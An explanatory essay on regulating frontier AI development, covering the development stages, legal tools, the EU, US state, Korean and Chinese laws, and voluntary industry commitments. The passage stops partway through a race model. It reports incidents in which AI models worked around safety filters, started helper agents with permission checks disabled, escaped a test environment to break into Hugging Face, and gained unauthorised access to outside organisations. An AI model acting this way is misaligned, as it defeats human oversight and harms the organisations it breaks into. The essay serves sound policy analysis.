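# Should the law govern how artificial intelligence is developed, and what precautions could it require?

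## What would a law on AI development regulate?

A law on AI development would regulate how companies build advanced artificial intelligence, rather than how customers later use it. It would usually apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan a laboratory experiment, whereas older AI systems did a single job such as sorting mail. Few companies build frontier models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

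Lawmakers can intervene at several stages in the making of an AI model, and some requirements are possible only before a certain stage has passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and monitoring afterwards. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, went through them quickly enough to serve as an example. Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026. By 9 June, fifteen weeks later, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed it as deprecated, meaning that it still ran but customers should move to a successor. Most of what outsiders know about its early history comes from its system card, Anthropic's own account of the model's training and tests.

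### Data and training

Developers start by collecting training data. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined pages that its crawler copied from public websites with other public and private datasets and with synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. It then removed duplicates and filtered the result. A law can require developers to record where their data came from, or to leave out dangerous material such as instructions for growing pathogens. They would have to exclude this material before training, because they have no dependable way to remove one piece of knowledge from a model without training it again.

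Training turns the data into a model. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training adjusts the weights further, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, until the model behaves as a useful assistant and declines harmful requests. The result is a set of files containing the weights. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough hardware can run the model, a process engineers call inference.

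Legislators have been drawn to compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a way to decide which models a law should cover, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations, and finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated quickly. If lawmakers set it at the level of the largest run and the trend holds, the largest run will be five times the threshold after one year and twenty-five times after two. By then, many models well behind the frontier will have crossed it too.

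Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the threshold can also miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. It was almost certainly trained with fewer than the 10^26 operations that SB 1047, a California bill of that year, had set as its threshold. The o1 models were strong partly because they calculated for longer when used, and a count of training compute leaves that out. Such a count also leaves out much of what a developer does with its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and the other half to inference, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

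Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier research. That is easier to administer, but it would miss a small firm that cheaply copies a large firm's model through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such answers.

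During training, a law could require the developer to notify an authority, guard the weights against theft, test intermediate versions, or work on machines with no outside connection (an air gap). Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous properties will probably appear in this phase, when they are also hardest to measure. After training, a government can no longer prevent the model from being made. It can only order the model deleted or decide who may hold the weights and run them.

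### Testing and use inside the company

Early signs in training suggested to Anthropic that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and the company held a 24-hour review, its first of the kind, before letting staff use the model widely. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems, because staff often use such models as agents, which have tools such as a file system and a web browser and work through tasks of many steps with little supervision. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored use inside the company. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic reports that the final version is greatly improved. Even so, a law that required only one test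 before use would have allowed staff to use the model.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why AI systems so easily escape regulation before release. Companies use versions internally that comply with any request, and may allow them to change code or start training runs. Rules modelled on those for consumer products apply when a product reaches the market, and before then there are no customers, journalists or outside researchers to notice a fault. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI statute applies to internal use.

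A law could require companies to log and monitor internal use and to report what they find. Anthropic already does some of this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 records cases in which the model worked around safety filters or started helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. Without logs, nobody could reconstruct such events when deciding whether to approve a release. Refusing approval also would not undo the work the model had already done. That work can include helping to develop the next model. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude".

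### Release and copying

In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work, and noted that its own safety policy had not required this. In June 2026 it released a later model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is available to the public and has filters that detect risky requests about cybersecurity and biology, while a few vetted partners receive Mythos 5 with the relevant filters lifted. A law on release can therefore regulate the filters and who gets access, as well as the model itself.

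Regulators would have little time to review a model before its release. Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic released it on 1 September. A six-month government review would have at least tripled the time between the two.

All these products are closed models. Customers use them over the internet while the weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its partners, so the developer can watch for misuse, repair a filter or cut a customer off. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Such open-weight models have research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources, but publication ends the developer's control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how users can copy, alter and pass on the files without the developer seeing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight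 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users can trivially disable any safeguards that come with the files, and counts thousands of open text models that users have retrained specifically to remove safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a repaired version helps only where people choose to install it.

A recall order would achieve little once an open-weight model has been published, because no register of the copies exists and deleting the original leaves every copy working. Any requirements a legislature sets for such a model therefore have to be met before publication. Open-weight models can have capabilities close to the frontier. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological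 weapons.

Stealing a model's weights has the same result as publishing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025. But Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Security duties that begin at release would come too late, because the weights are worth stealing months earlier.

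### Operation and withdrawal

While a closed model is in service, a law can still require monitoring, reports of serious incidents, better filters, and a kill switch to halt the system. Withdrawing the model is simple in principle. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, and the company gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. But some of the cloud services through which Amazon and Google offer the same models set their own retirement dates, so an order to the developer alone might leave a model running elsewhere.

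Retiring a model also leaves its weights intact. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of later models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It can revive a retired model, and a thief can still steal one. A legislature that wanted to eliminate a dangerous model would have to explicitly order the deletion of its weights.

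### The legal tools, from weakest to strongest

A government can impose any of these demands on a developer more or less strictly. The usual tools, from weakest to strongest, all have precedents in other industries.

| Tool | What it means for a developer | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it | Film age ratings in the United States, which the industry runs itself |
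| Duty to disclose | Publish or file certain facts, then act as it sees fit | The prospectus a company issues before it sells shares to the public |
| Duty to meet a standard | Satisfy fixed requirements, with checks and penalties | US car safety rules: makers certify their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall |
| Liability for harm | Pay for the damage its product causes | Product liability for defective goods |
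| Licensing | Wait for approval before acting | Drug approval; the certification of a new aircraft type |
| Ban | Refrain altogether | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 |

Companies and lawmakers have already attempted or proposed several of these. In May 2024, 20 leading companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The same analysis finds that the US state bills that became law are the modest ones, centered on publishing a safety plan. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state seek damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or to losses above $500 million. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023.

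Liability is the hardest of the tools to rank. It does not require specific precautions in advance, but a company that expects to pay large enough damages may take precautions that no regulator had thought of. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage would exceed everything the company owns. With open-weight models, it is also unclear whether the original developer or the person who altered the model should pay.

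The precedents for standards and licensing fit AI only partly. Car regulators can tolerate self-certification because makers can recall faulty cars. The developer of a closed model can do something similar, but the publisher of an open one cannot. Drug law is closer to what advocates of licensing want because it covers development. As Kwon and Casper note, companies submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a drug maker's actions seldom make a medicine riskier once it has shipped, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Financial law therefore mostly supervises the firm, and they want AI law to do the same. The comparison with finance suits closed models, because the developer keeps changing the filters and tools around the weights. It does not suit open-weight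 models, because no firm remains in charge after publication and only a check beforehand can prevent the release of a dangerous model.

Licensing and bans intervene earliest, and they do the most damage if lawmakers have misjudged the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Anyone proposing to regulate AI development therefore has to establish whether a law is needed, given what developers already do and what existing rules cover, and if so, which precautions would prevent enough harm to justify their drawbacks.

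## Which binding rules on AI development exist now?

The European Union, South Korea, China and California all have binding rules on AI development, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jurisdictions and found that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The common claim that AI development is unregulated is therefore fair only as a description of US federal statute. Several of these laws can apply to the same company at once, such as a San Francisco developer that also sells in Paris and Seoul.

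### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Much of it concerns uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter on general-purpose models comes closest to regulating development.

The chapter has two tiers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The lower tier normally covers models that generate language, images or video and were trained using at least 10^23 computing operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

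Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk": it is as capable as the most advanced models, and could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. Providers in this tier have four further duties:

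- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the lower tier's paperwork, but not from any of these four duties. Someone who modifies another company's model counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less than that, so people who do it take on no duties under this chapter.

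The four duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies can follow it or show that they comply another way. Under the code, as CSIS describes it, a developer must have outsiders evaluate its model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to a person's health.

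These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU delayed other parts of the AI Act, but it did not change this timetable for general-purpose models. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was passed because technical standards were late and the burden on business was heavier than legislators had expected. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

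The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm WSGR. The Commission has few staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the 140 people in its AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

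### The first European test case

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Earlier that summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The AI Office's questions to developers cover outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments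 they cannot break out of.

The European Union's AI Act may not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion is meant to avoid undermining research (Recital 25). Lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the Commission therefore has no authority over such testing.

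Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exclusion ends when a company's own staff start using a system, rather than at public release, because that use puts the system into service. The Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placement on the market, namely use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Under the same guidelines, if the Commission rejects a provider's claim that its model is harmless, the provider's duties apply from when the model met the compute threshold, often during training. The exclusion also covers only the time before release, so a company can hardly rely on it when testing a model that is already on sale.

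The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. The companies have the better argument on the Act's wording about the first tests of an unreleased model, but a weaker one about a model that their staff use every day. A model that was never available in the EU may fall outside the Act. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available there. In September the Commission's spokesman nevertheless mentioned recalling models as a last resort.

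### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. It is a much milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. CSIS mistakenly gives its starting date as January 2027, which is the date for New York's law.

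A company covered by SB 53 must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model and its risk assessments. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

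SB 53 also requires the company to follow the framework it has published. This makes a formerly voluntary promise enforceable, but the company still decides how much to promise. If its framework lets it release a risky model after modest testing, the state can't use SB 53 to demand more. The law therefore works best against a company that promises strict precautions and then doesn't follow them.

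New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, but after amendments it covers the same companies as SB 53 and imposes similar duties. CSIS notes two differences: the usual deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, and legislators removed the protection for whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to CSIS, Illinois has since approved a third such law, SB 315, which goes further by requiring outside evaluation.

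### South Korea and China

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry and places duties on businesses, such as labelling AI-generated content and, for large foreign firms, appointing a local representative. A decree under the act sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for the most powerful systems. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a way to handle safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

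On paper, this regulates development more extensively than the American state laws do. But the largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), too little to deter a company with billions in revenue, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act's effect will depend on the ministry's orders and on how much companies value their reputation in Korea.

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public, and China has no threshold based on compute. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and respect intellectual property. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.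 In practice, this is close to requiring a license to release a service, which neither the EU nor any American state does.

The Chinese rules were written largely to control content. They forbid output that incites subversion, damages national unity, discriminates or spreads false information. A model that answers political questions as the authorities wish could still be dangerous if used in a laboratory or on a computer network. The rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to them. Authorities can suspend a service that violates the rules and impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

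### Thresholds, and how early the duties begin

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest fine | Applies from | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Notification during training; the rest is disputed |
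| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; developer revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California; faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Broadly as in California |
| South Korea, framework act | For the safety duties, systems above 10^26 operations | Manage risks and incidents; report to the ministry | 30 million won | January 2026; fines suspended for at least a year | Risk management over the whole life cycle |
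| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public | Lawful training data, content controls, security assessment, registration | Set by other laws; service can be suspended | August 2023 | Training data and a check before launch, but only for public services |

The tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds greatly changes how many models each law covers. CSIS counted the models in Epoch AI's database in May 2026 and found three above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's upper tier covers about eighteen models, and California's law covers three, from two companies. The real numbers are probably higher, because several leading developers no longer disclose their training compute and outsiders cannot always estimate it. The difference will also matter less over time. If training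 compute keeps growing fivefold a year, frontier models will go from the lower threshold to the higher in about 17 months.

The fines differ even more. California's maximum is fixed at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the level at which the law starts to apply in full. In Europe, a company of that size could be fined about fifteen times as much, and the maximum rises with turnover. However, California can fine a company separately for each violation.

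None of the five regimes requires permission to begin training or sets conditions for how training is done, such as isolation from the internet. The earliest specific duty is in the EU, where a developer must notify the Commission that a large model is coming, but the notification does not give the Commission power to stop the work. California's rules cover internal use more clearly than the EU's do. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of such risks, by default every three months. These summaries would help the state learn of a problem like those found in Mythos Preview before the model was released, although the state would still depend on the company's own account.

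Few governments are equipped to check such accounts. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed what some governments do in private.

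### The gap in US federal law

For a little over a year, the federal government had a binding rule that covered AI training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used existing emergency powers to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the federal duty to report, but the state laws still use the threshold.

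The Trump administration came close to imposing a new requirement in spring 2026, after Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could find flaws in software. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, on a plan to release such models only "after they've been proven safe". Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, is much weaker. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

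Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, though Congress could still create one. A developer that declines to take part breaks no law, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release.

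The government can restrict access to AI models without an AI statute. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen, according to CSIS. Export law let it do this almost immediately. These controls limit who may use a model, but they do not require the developer to test, monitor or report on it.

### The dispute over preemption

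Because there is no federal statute, the state laws are the main binding rules on frontier developers in the United States. The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress want federal law to override them, which is called preemption. They argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for a product they sell nationwide, and that the burden would slow the United States in its competition with China. Opponents reply that preemption without a federal replacement would leave developers with almost no binding duties. CSIS thinks the states have been useful testing grounds and that their laws could serve as models for a national one.

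Congress has so far declined to act. In 2025 it considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That November, Republicans were again seeking support for language that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" rules. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. SB 53 has no general federal AI statute to conflict with.

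In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in a draft bill. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The suspension would cover the laws California and New York have passed, which govern development, whereas many other state AI laws deal with particular uses. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. At the current rate, training compute would grow 125-fold before the suspension ended.

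Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, following the November 2026 midterm elections, so Republicans will need Democratic support to preempt state AI laws. Trump can veto any strict rules that Democrats pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an opening for a light federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thinks a federal standard is possible, with tougher oversight, but does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws. The obvious bargain would give Democrats national duties for developers and give Republicans preemption of the state laws. Its value for safety would depend on whether the national duties were at least as strong as California's, and on what happened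 to the state laws if a later Congress weakened the national duties.

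## Are developers' own commitments enough without a law?

American AI companies chose most of their precautions themselves, and there are good reasons to leave the choice with them, since developers know their systems better than any official does. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its own test results, although no law required it to. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An outside inspector might not have known enough to make either decision. President Trump has made the same point, telling reporters that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

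A company can also change its own rules faster than a legislature can change the law. The EU could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until two years after the Act became law. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic published two versions of its main safety policy and a separate compliance framework. US House Speaker Mike Johnson says that technical progress has already made obsolete the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that voluntary measures let companies try out different methods and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk.

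Companies also have reputations to protect. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump said, as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) contains a mathematical version of this argument, in which developers share a market in proportion to their speed and a careless one loses everything if customers find out. Suppose carelessness makes a developer 50% faster than its one rival, and so takes its market share from half to 60%. Leaving aside accidents and the cost of precautions, carelessness is then more profitable on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in six. Reputation can therefore restrain a company only if outsiders have a fair chance of learning what it does.

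### The White House accord

The Trump administration has chosen to rely mainly on self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the signatories. Each company promised four things, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out in detail:

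- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and that keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and corrects any faults
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people

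Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, though it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

The accord had no timetable at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, agreed on one on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

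These deadlines make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can embarrass a company that stays silent but cannot fine it.

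The auditors' task is also narrow. They are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The companies don't have to publish the results, so customers may never learn of a bad audit. California's SB 53 could partly make up for the accord's lack of a penalty, because a company that copied its accord promises into its published safety framework would make them enforceable in California.

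### The unpublished review framework

A second voluntary arrangement, which Executive Order 14409 had called for, covers the weeks before a model's release. A draft of the order proposed a 90-day review, but after industry objected, the signed version allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On 4 August 2026 officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it.

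Outsiders know about the framework only through people familiar with the meeting. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security, without clearly defining either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's own staff have limited access. If the reports are right, this would briefly restrict internal use, which most existing laws barely cover. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release.

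The secrecy drew objections from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to the companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" agreed behind closed doors. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Keeping the tests classified may be justified, because a published list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker. That would not justify hiding which models qualify or what the companies have agreed to do, since customers need to see the rules before they can punish a company for breaking them.

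### How companies have kept earlier promises

The 2026 accord resembles the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Nine more companies joined later. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed both the commitments and the accord. The first commitment was to have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous behaviour. Others were to protect model weights, share information about risks, and report publicly on what models can do.

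Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

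A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep details of their security private. Some low scorers also develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The scores therefore probably understate what the companies did. But a high score does not show that the commitments changed anything, because a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. Nobody can tell from public information how much the companies did or whether the commitments made a difference, since the White House created no system for monitoring compliance. The new accord provides for auditors, but the public still will not be able to answer these questions if the auditors' findings stay private.

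A second group of researchers examined how much companies promise in the first place. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

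| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers also work for SaferAI, an organisation that helped G42 write its framework. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. So most companies could promise far more without inventing anything new.

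The gap is widest for governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. The accord's internal teams, external auditors and board committees address this weakness, and if the companies follow through, their governance scores should rise. The accord does less to get companies to state how much risk they would accept. All twelve scored below 25% on this, and without such a limit an auditor has little to measure a company's risk against.

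Companies have also broken promises outright. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. An earlier draft of the framework set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and xAI left those limits out of the final version, which it published in August 2025.

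Duball, citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before one of them broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. OpenAI had the second-highest score for its framework and the highest for keeping its 2023 commitments, but good marks for published policies evidently did not prevent this failure.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it published a new version of its policy, which openly dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The 34% score is for the previous version of the policy.

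Anthropic's reasoning may well be correct, but it means the company with the highest-rated framework would no longer promise to stop if its competitors kept going. A voluntary promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a model is dangerous enough to trigger it, and by then a company that keeps the promise may lose its position in the market.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents how quickly it could finish without precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as planned with probability *s* and otherwise causes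 a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

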